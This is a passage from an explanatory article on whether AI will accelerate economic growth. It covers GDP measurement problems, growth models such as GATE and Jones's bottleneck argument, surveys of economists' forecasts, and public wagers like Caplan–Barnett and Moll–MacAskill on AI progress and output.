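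For now, executives mostly expect people to change jobs rather than lose them in large numbers. Large firms expect to cut staff in finance and skilled services, while smaller ones often expect AI to help them grow slightly. David Mericle, Goldman Sachs' chief US economist, doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share was already falling long before generative AI, though replacing workers with AI would also be expected to lower it.

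### What official statistics could miss

GDP mostly counts things at the price people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it directly. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to Americans in 2024 beyond what they paid, or about 0.3% of GDP. That value has probably grown since. Free search engines and maps caused the same problem before 2022, so the uncounted benefit can hide an acceleration in growth only if it is growing faster than it used to.

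Official statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its price by 10%, and the product becomes 20% more useful. The price for the same usefulness has fallen by about 8% ($1.10/1.20 \approx 0.92$), so real output is up by 20%. If statisticians treat the whole price rise as inflation, they record no growth. The Federal Reserve economists think AI features may explain part of the recent rise in software prices. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of November's revision to new figures for software prices, so revisions to this one series can noticeably change measured GDP.

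This error is too small to hide a transformation, though. If software investment is 2.5% of GDP, understating its growth by 10 percentage points a year lowers measured GDP growth by a quarter of a point. Errors in the price of AI that firms use up in making other products mostly cancel out in GDP. If statisticians record too little output at the AI company, they also record too little input at its customers, and so overstate the customers' own contribution to GDP. This makes it harder to tell which industry AI has improved. In services such as law, if statisticians miss a price cut, a firm's output can appear to fall when it is doing as much work as before.

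A third possibility is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $9.5 million. The redesign is a valuable investment, but the accounts don't count it as output, so productivity appears to drop by 5%. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual work and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity then jumps by 16%, although the true gain is 10%. For a whole economy, roughly,

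$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} - s_I\, g_I + s_K\, g_K$$

where $g$ is growth and the first two terms refer to TFP. $I$ is the uncounted investment and $s_I$ its size relative to output. $K$ is the stock of know-how it has built up, and $s_K$ is the share of income that this stock earns. Early in a boom, $I$ grows quickly while $K$ is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later, the returns on $K$ make it too high.

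The J-curve could easily hide a few tenths of a point of growth. It could hide 3 points for one year only if American firms increased their uncounted spending by about 3% of GDP, or nearly $1 trillion, in that year. By comparison, Gulf News cites estimates that total private AI investment worldwide could exceed $2 trillion in 2026, but the national accounts already include the computers and buildings in that sum.

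### Telling a delay from an absence

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco branch, said in February that most national studies found "limited evidence of a significant AI effect", according to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*. She thought it might be too early to see the results, or that the economy might simply not have changed yet. Waiting for the national figures to settle the matter could take a very long time, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. If it typically strays about 1.2 points from its average, and each year's deviation is independent, a lasting increase of $d$ points becomes clear after about

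$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.2}{d}\right)^2 \text{ years}$$

An extra half point of growth would take 23 years to detect, a full point about six years, and 3 points less than a year. The lack of a clear signal is therefore strong evidence against very fast growth so far, but almost no evidence against the moderate forecasts.

More detailed data could settle the question sooner. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, whether heavy investment coincides with productivity gains, and whether exposed workers' prospects change permanently. If the gains are only delayed, firms that adopted AI early should also become more productive than similar firms that adopted it later, and the gap should widen as the early adopters reorganise. The share of working hours in which people use AI should also rise well above 6%.

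Suppose instead that people used AI in a quarter of their working hours and early adopters had used it for five years, but neither they nor the exposed industries showed larger gains than others. Delay would then be a much less convincing explanation, particularly if firms also began to cancel their subscriptions. If firms kept paying more each year, it would be more likely that statisticians were missing the benefit or that firms were using AI to take customers from one another. Taking customers can be worth paying for even when total output doesn't rise.

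## Would highly capable AI make the whole economy grow much faster?

The national figures so far come from an economy in which people use AI lightly and do nearly all the work themselves, so they are a poor guide to one in which AI could do most jobs. People who expect such AI still disagree about whether growth would then be 3% a year or 30%, and much of the disagreement is about the work that AI would leave to people.

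### How growth could feed itself

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is machines and buildings, $L$ is labour, $A$ stands for the stock of useful ideas and $\alpha$ is about one third. Doubling $K$ alone raises output by only 26%, because each worker can use only so much equipment. Firms can't order more people the way they order machines, so investment by itself soon stops raising growth. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit. Investors could buy more labour as well as more machines, and doubling both doubles output, which pays for the next doubling.

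The speed of this loop depends on what the machines cost. Let $i$ be the share of output that people invest, $v$ the dollars of machines it takes to produce a dollar of output a year, and $d$ the share of machines that wears out each year. If machines do all the work, the economy grows at

$$g = \frac{i}{v} - d$$

Suppose people invest 40% of output, 10% of machines wear out each year, and it takes $2 of machines to produce $1 of output a year. Output then grows 10% a year. If the machines cost half as much, it grows 30% a year, even if nobody has another new idea.

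New ideas would speed up growth further. Any number of firms can use the same program or chemical formula at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output with the ideas it already has. It can also have twice as many researchers, whose new ideas raise everyone's productivity. If the first doubling takes ten years and each doubling raises productivity by 20%, the second takes 8.3 years and the third 6.9. If this pattern continued forever, output would become infinite after 60 years. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, but growth would keep accelerating until it hit a limit that this calculation leaves out.

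In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agree that standard growth theory implies this. Besiroglu, a research scientist, uses the theory to explain why electricity and computers never caused explosive growth. Neither could replace human labor in general, so growth was still limited by the human population, which can't grow by more than a few percent a year. Copies of an AI system could multiply as fast as firms could build chips to run them.

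Even if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour, explosive growth may not follow. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and put the chance of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% on that assumption. Much of Erdil and Besiroglu's doubt comes from regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend.

### Epoch AI's model of the transition

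Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model quantifies the loop. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and investment, including investment in making more chips, designing faster ones and finding better AI methods. Together, these investments increase effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of all tasks. AI labour adds to human labour, output rises, and the planner has more to invest the following year.

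The model produces very fast growth long before AI can do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that under the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to have automated roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, then changed three of its assumptions to see whether growth would slow. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value they create and so invest less. They also assumed that investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and that people who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks. With all three changes, the world economy in the model still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, which is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes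 explosive around full automation.

The model's dates are much less believable. Its default run predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the same run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas even generous estimates of private AI investment in 2026 are nearer $2 trillion. Potlogea and Ho argue that the world may be investing too little, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that, but they also accept that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see. Either way, real investment is far below what the model's early growth depends on, so its growth rates for a given share of automated tasks are probably too high as well.

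Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has similar doubts. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, he writes that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although the model produces such growth with some reasonable settings. He expects growth that fast to take longer and thinks the model may be wrong.

Critics say GATE overstates growth in some ways and understates it in others. It assumes that firms adopt AI without delay, doesn't separately model the robots that physical work would need, and includes no companies with enough market power to hold back supply. These omissions make its predicted growth too fast. But GATE also leaves out growth in total factor productivity and doesn't allow AI to improve its own software rapidly without more chips, which makes its predicted growth too slow. There is no good reason to think that these errors cancel out.

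### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

The economist Charles Jones doubts that growth would accelerate so quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls slow tasks like this "weak links", another term for bottleneck tasks.

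A simple example shows how much they matter. Suppose people do all the work in an economy, and let $s$ be the share of costs, and so of workers, in the tasks that AI is about to take over. If the elasticity of substitution between these tasks and the rest is 0.5, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{s}{x} + \frac{1-s}{h}\right)^{-1}$$

where $x$ is how much of the AI's tasks the economy does and $h$ is how much of the remaining tasks people do. Both start at 1, and so does output.

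Now suppose AI does its tasks for free and without limit. The term $s/x$ disappears. If the displaced workers do nothing else, $h$ stays at 1 and output rises to $1/(1-s)$. If they all move to the remaining tasks, $h$ also rises to $1/(1-s)$, and output becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

The last two columns below show the growth this would add if workers do move and the change happens steadily over 10 or 30 years.

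| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if they move | Extra growth a year over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 15% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times | 32% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

The top row is about the size of the software industry. In a talk that Balsinde (2026) summarises, Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2%. An AI system that programmed perfectly but could do nothing else might therefore barely affect growth. If AI could do half of all work, the economy would be four times larger. Reaching that size within ten years would add about 15% a year to GDP, while taking thirty years would add less than 5%.

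Besiroglu's argument in the debate also fits this arithmetic. He argues that AI could raise output by a factor of ten to a hundred even if it couldn't do a quarter of tasks, and the table gives a factor of 16 for that case. He also suggests that, with three quarters of tasks automated, it might take ten times as many AI workers to match the effect of doubling all human labour. The formula requires only three times as many, so he was being cautious. But if nobody moves to the remaining quarter of tasks, output can rise at most fourfold, even with unlimited AI labour.

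The figures in the table depend heavily on the elasticity. For any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the gain when workers move is $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. Making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0, by 4 at 0.5 and by 32 at 0.8. GATE's default is about 0.6, which multiplies output by 5.8. GATE therefore includes bottlenecks that are only slightly weaker than those in this example.

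Making tasks free is also an extreme assumption, since chips and electricity cost money. If AI instead cuts the cost of half of all tasks by 90%, output rises only 2.3-fold, or about 9% a year over ten years, which would still be extraordinary for a rich country. The example also leaves out that higher output would pay for more machines and research, which would raise output further, so its estimate could be too low as well as too high.

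### How quickly AI could take over the rest

In the formula, output quadruples whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. Going from 90% of tasks automated to 95% therefore multiplies output by as much as going from 0% to 50%. If AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows by about 2% a year. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, AI would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, which would halve the human share roughly every five years.

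Past automation has been nearer the slow end. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving at their actual pace. By this estimate, most of the gain came from giving machines more kinds of work. But nobody kept records of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to reconstruct them. They call this step "heroic", and the paper is still a preliminary draft.

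They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up for at least fifty years or until the explosion, if that comes first. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

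Some critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to happen sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that new ideas in the model improve productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most.

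Matt Clancy, the economist in the 2023 debate, had already answered a similar objection. He argues that companies have always had this incentive, and that it has grown along with wages, but economic growth hasn't accelerated. He describes an economy in which inventing things involves a huge number of essential tasks. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of researchers to help with the others. But ideas also get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work every year, and growth stays at 2%.

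In Clancy's example, machines take over 10% of the remaining research tasks each year. After ten years, people would be doing only 35% of the original tasks, with nearly three times as many researchers on each. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, economic growth would reach about 5% a year, which would be remarkable but still far short of explosive growth.

Besiroglu thinks AI will break the historical pattern because earlier machines each took over a narrow piece of work and often required expensive changes to everything around them. A system as general as a person could take over many tasks at once, and companies could extend its abilities by spending more on computing power. He expects chips that can automate 90% of tasks to arrive within a few decades of chips that can automate 20%. A bottleneck would then delay explosive growth, but once it was removed, growth would jump because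 all the productivity it had held back would become useful at once.

Clancy's historical evidence is strong for technologies that replace one kind of labour at a time, but much weaker for AI that could learn a new job without a new machine, if such AI is built. Still, the need for new machines caused only some of the delays that earlier technologies faced. A few decades to go from 20% to 90% is also a wide range. The formula gives growth of about 52% a year if it takes ten years, and about 11% if it takes forty.

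In 2023, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while Clancy gave 10 to 20%. Explosive growth here means at least 20% a year for a decade. Clancy also doubted that economists' models were reliable so far outside historical experience, and this problem also affects forecasts of slow growth.

Growth on this scale may not make workers richer. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh, which Cunningham summarises, AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year, but wages fall by about 85%. People can earn high wages while only they can do the bottleneck tasks that everything else depends on. Once machines can do those tasks too, employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

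### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The forecasts took about eight hours on average. The groups' median forecasts were all close to 2.5% growth a year up to 2030.

Respondents also gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it matched people on cost and reliability.

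| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks; do years of research in months or days | 14% | 3.3% |

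These growth forecasts are less surprising than they look, because they are averages for the five years before AI reaches the abilities in the scenario, which would leave little time for AI to affect growth. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in that period, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. The median economist's 80% range runs from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues note that none of the groups forecasts growth close to 30%.

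The economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. In the bottleneck formula, making 11% of tasks free has the same effect. The economists therefore seem to expect that AI able to outdo people at most tasks would take over only a small part of people's work, or would save little by doing so. The reasons they gave include slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some also thought rapid progress could cause unrest or put so many people out of work that output would suffer.

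The survey could also miss a boom, because its growth questions cover only 2025–29 and 2045–49. If AI doubled output during the 2030s and growth then returned to normal, a respondent who foresaw this could still have answered 2.5% for both periods. Respondents also saw past growth rates displayed prominently as they answered, and Karger and his co-authors think this may have kept the forecasts too close to those rates.

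It's hard to know how well these economists represent their profession. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and his co-authors gave more weight to underrepresented career stages and regions, which changed the results very little, but weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people who accept an invitation and people who don't.

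### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, who collected many of the published forecasts, concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters mostly accept the same economic theory but make different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year is based on the abilities of early AI models, while GATE's 30% assumes that AI will eventually do everything.

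Karger and colleagues tested this claim by dividing up the variance (a measure of spread) in their economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
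| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty. About 98% of the part that comes from disagreement is about how AI would affect growth, and only 2% is about how far AI will advance. The result is nearly the same for 2050.

Both conclusions could be right about the people they cover. The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add only about 1 percentage point to growth by 2030, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by 0.13 points. Among people who think rapid progress would bring 20% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 2 points. Cunningham's comparison includes forecasters like that, but the survey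 had very few.

Another problem is that the scenarios stop at 2030, even for the questions about 2050. Suppose two economists agree about AI in 2030, but one expects it to do nearly all work by 2045 and the other expects it to stall. Their growth forecasts for 2050 will differ because of AI, but the calculation will count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and his co-authors also acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI abilities within the same scenario. They think the effect was small, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same assumptions: faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

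Jones's view is a good counterexample to the strongest version of Cunningham's claim. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) emphasises that Jones accepts that AI has improved very rapidly and will keep doing so, yet expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. But his reason is that people will keep doing some essential tasks for a long time, which could be read as a forecast about what AI will be able to do or about how much the economy depends on those tasks.

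Forecasters could separate the two questions by agreeing on how much work AI does, rather than on how capable it is. For example, they might all assume that between 2030 and 2040 AI takes over tasks that make up half of today's labour costs, at a tenth of the cost. In that case, the formula gives extra growth of about 9% a year. An economist who accepted the assumption and still forecast 3% would be disagreeing about economics, perhaps because they expect displaced workers to stay unemployed.

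## The public bets on AI progress and growth

Some of the people in this dispute have put money on it. To do so they had to agree on a condition that somebody could check, which few forecasts of "transformative" AI include. The stakes also imply a probability. Someone who risks $a$ to win $b$ breaks even if their chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

so risking $1,000 to win $4,000 pays off on average only if the chance is above 20%. That is where the bet breaks even, and neither side necessarily believes that number.

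In the table, the optimist is whoever bets on rapid AI progress or a dramatic economic change. Matthew Barnett appears four times, once as the sceptic. Two of his bets are against Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had won all 24 of his earlier public bets.

| Optimist and stake | Sceptic and stake | The optimist wins if | Deadline | Optimist's break-even chance | State in late 2026 |
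|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm-Burger and Tomás B., even odds | Barnett and Besiroglu | AI reaches agreed milestones | Start of 2026 | 50% | The sceptics conceded early and paid |
| Barnett, $500 | Caplan, $500 | An AI gets an A on at least five of six economics exams | 30 January 2029 | 50% | Open, with Barnett well ahead |
| Brundage, $20,000 | Marcus, $2,000 | AI can do eight of ten hard tasks | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
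| Barnett, $1,000 in shares | Sanders, $4,000 in shares | World output or energy use rises 30% above its earlier yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | 20% | Open |
| Barnett, $500 in shares | Caplan, $2,000 in shares | World output rises 30% above its earlier yearly peak | 1 January 2043 | 20% | Open |
| Karnofsky, $1,000 | Caplan, $5,000 | World output is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% | Open |
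| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen, $60,000 | Moll and Ho, $240,000 | US output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | 20% | Open |

### Bets on what AI can do

In January 2023 Caplan reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm. Barnett challenged him to a bet, and Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*. Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each, and grade its answers as he would a student's. An A- counts as an A. Because Caplan marks the exams, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam and substitute an earlier one.

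Caplan argued from base rates. He thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. One of his readers objected that this rule is nearly always right but misses every technology that succeeds. The rule also doesn't fit the bet very well, because AI could fall short of its economic promise and still pass exams.

He had a more specific forecast too. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI has a chance $p$ of an A on each exam, independently of the others, its chance of at least five in six is

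$$6p^5(1-p) + p^6$$

With $p$ at one half, this is 11%. By his own forecast, Caplan had an 89% chance of winning the even-odds bet.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. An A required only 60. Barnett ran the exam separately and gave it 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. On a question about credit markets, GPT-4 answered "false" in Caplan's run and "true" in Barnett's, so Barnett was reasonable to doubt that it could already get As on five out of six exams.

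*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on an exam where 50 was enough for an A. Caplan used a newer exam because he suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers during training, though friends assured him that it hadn't.

Caplan still didn't concede, because he thought he had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is about right if GPT-4 would get an A on nine exams out of ten, since the formula then gives Barnett an 89% chance of winning. By July 2023 Caplan was writing that Barnett seemed likely to win, and in early 2025 a prediction market put Caplan's chance at 7%. There is no public record of the six-exam test, so the bet is formally unsettled. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, and Barnett's main remaining risk is probably a dispute over marking.

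Barnett had learned this lesson by losing a bet. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who later argued for explosive growth against Clancy, bet that AI would not reach certain milestones before 2026. They conceded before anyone had shown that a milestone had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86% on a test of general knowledge, for example, but the bet required 80% in every one of the test's 57 subjects. Barnett explained on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he had overestimated how long AI would take and hadn't noticed that he would lose if past trends simply continued. One of the winners took the money but kept the option of returning it if progress turned out to be slow.

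Gary Marcus has mostly offered bets that nobody accepted. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his optimism about AI. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, asked him to bet on that forecast, after an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk took neither bet. He would probably have lost the second, since *2025 in AI predictions* grades his forecast "mostly false", though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

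Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them. Six require the abilities of an ordinary adult or a professional, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, making a Nobel-level discovery, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

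Even if AI does all six easier tasks, Brundage needs it to do two of the last four. Converting the proofs looks the most achievable. In January 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to do this before 2030. Brundage would still need a book, a screenplay or a discovery, and success on the first two depends heavily on the judges' taste.

A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This protects Brundage if, for example, no company tries to produce a prize-worthy novel, but the judges would then have to estimate whether AI could have written one. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots.

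Brundage took very unfavourable odds. He needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, but forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. Both men will donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities. Marcus also expected that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

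*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes another bet, on AI companies' sales. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) staked $25,000 against one. Under the bet's terms, a crash requires at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion of data-centre equipment. The reported revenue rates at OpenAI and Anthropic are more than 40 and 160 times those limits, respectively. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but they can't be wrong by that much, so Marcus has almost certainly won.

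### Bets on world output

Barnett's two growth bets use nearly the same condition, and Caplan gives the terms of both in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if real gross world product in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year.

The bet with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance of such growth, also lets Barnett win if the world's primary energy consumption jumps by 30%. Energy use doesn't depend on how statisticians adjust for prices, so it could show a boom that doesn't appear in the output figures. This may not help Barnett much, though, since in late 2024 the median forecast for the Metaculus question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* was 2082.

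Barnett and his opponents measure their stakes in American shares bought in July 2023. If Barnett wins his second bet, Caplan owes him whatever $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 is worth by then. Caplan reasons that a fixed $2,000 would be trivial in a world whose economy had grown as fast as Barnett expects.

Caplan argues against explosive growth because he thinks the world is full of bottlenecks, particularly political ones. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when it can take a decade to get building permits, and he expects regulation to slow AI as it has slowed nuclear power. Barnett needs only 30% growth to win, so Caplan is arguing against a stronger claim than the one he bet on. One of Caplan's readers replied that countries that allowed AI could outcompete those that blocked it.

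However, a single permissive country would have a hard time winning the bet for Barnett. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output removes every obstacle while the rest of the world grows by 3%. For world output to rise by 30%, that country has to grow by

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.75 \times 0.03}{0.25} = 1.11$$

or 111% in one year. So Caplan's doubling would be necessary if only one large economy took off. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance in September 2025, which leaves Barnett slightly below his break-even point.

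Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI compares it to the industrial revolution, made a different kind of bet. He expects AI to change the world dramatically but isn't sure the change will be good. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it.

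Quadrupling in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, far below the 30% in Barnett's bets. But the longer the acceleration takes to arrive, the faster it has to be:

| World growth stays at 3% until | Growth then needed each year to 2044 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.2% |
| 2034 | 11.5% |
| 2039 | 21% |

If the world economy grew 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other nineteen, Barnett would win his growth bets, but Karnofsky would lose his because the economy would be only 2.3 times larger. Karnofsky's bet doesn't require AI to be the cause of the change, so he would win if a war halved world output.

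Karnofsky lets Caplan decide the result, but Caplan has to consider output as it "conceptually" was, including production that official figures leave out. For instance, he would count anything AI systems were building in space for their own purposes. This solves part of a wider problem that the economist Philip Trammell describes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. He argues that real GDP works well for comparing countries today but is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be more prosperous. The drawback of Karnofsky's solution is that he has to trust his opponent's judgement.

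### The bet of August 2026

The largest of these bets began on X on 14 August 2026, when the economist Benjamin Moll proposed it. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day, and the two agreed by the next evening. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* consists of three separate bets, all at 4 to 1. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, so Ho carries most of the sceptics' risk. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Tabarrok says he thinks both sides are sincere and that he would take Moll's side.

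The main condition compares a quarter's real GDP per person, $G_Q$, with the highest value in any quarter up to a year earlier:

$$G_Q \ge 1.15 \times \max_{q \le Q-4} G_q$$

Measuring growth from the earlier peak stops the optimists from winning just because the economy recovers from a recession. Suppose the highest GDP per person up to the second quarter of 2029 is $80,000, and it reaches $93,000 in the second quarter of 2030. That is 16% above the peak, so the quarter qualifies. Suppose instead that GDP per person peaks at $80,000 in early 2029, falls to $70,000 that spring in a recession, and recovers to $84,000 a year later. It has grown by 20% in a year but is only 5% above the peak, so the quarter doesn't qualify.

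The one-year limit also rules out growth that is fast but steady. If GDP per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, Americans would be 2.5 times as rich, but MacAskill's side would still lose the bet.

The parties use the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's series, adjusted by the bureau's price index, so that nobody can pick a more convenient measure later. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they allow for revisions by waiting for the bureau's third estimate of that quarter, which normally comes about three months after the quarter ends. Otherwise the optimists win as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions can't reverse the result. If the bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but the parties haven't chosen one yet.

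Under the terms of the bet, only human beings count as people. Without this clause, the optimists could lose because the government changed how it counted the population. If output rose by 20% and statisticians added enough AI systems to raise the population by 10%, output per "person" would rise by only 9%.

Indexing the stakes to consumer prices protects their purchasing power. At 3% inflation, Moll's $40,000 would become about $50,000 by early 2034. Unlike the shares in Barnett's bets, though, indexed stakes don't let the winner gain from a boom. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, while the other winners would receive cash.

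No third party holds the stakes in escrow, so the bettors don't have to tie up $300,000 for seven years. But the other clauses don't stop a loser from refusing to pay, and the winner would have only the loser's reputation to rely on. Because the bets are separate, a default by Ho wouldn't affect the bet between Moll and MacAskill.

The condition also doesn't mention AI, despite the title. Wartime growth could in principle meet it, as American growth in the early 1940s suggests.

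Even the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which American GDP grows by 15% a year, falls just short of the threshold if the population grows by 0.5%, because growth per person is then 14.4%. The optimists would probably still win if growth was speeding up, because a later quarter would pass the threshold. Jack Clark presented the scenario in October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, and Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* stresses that it isn't a prediction.

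### The record so far

The optimists have won one capability bet and are well ahead in another. The sceptics would have won the bet that Musk declined, and Brundage's bet has another year to run. Of the two bets that went well for the optimists, the exam bet depends only on test scores, and the 2022 bet's milestones included test scores and a training run costing about $1 billion. Test scores and spending on training had both been rising quickly for years. Brundage's tasks depend much more on judgement, and several require work that very few people can do.

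None of this tells us much about the growth bets. One of Caplan's readers pointed out in 2023 that passing exams isn't an economically useful job, and GPT-4's A had no visible effect on GDP. The optimists could win the growth bets in any year, but the sceptics can't win until the deadline, so the fact that the sceptics haven't won yet isn't evidence against their view.

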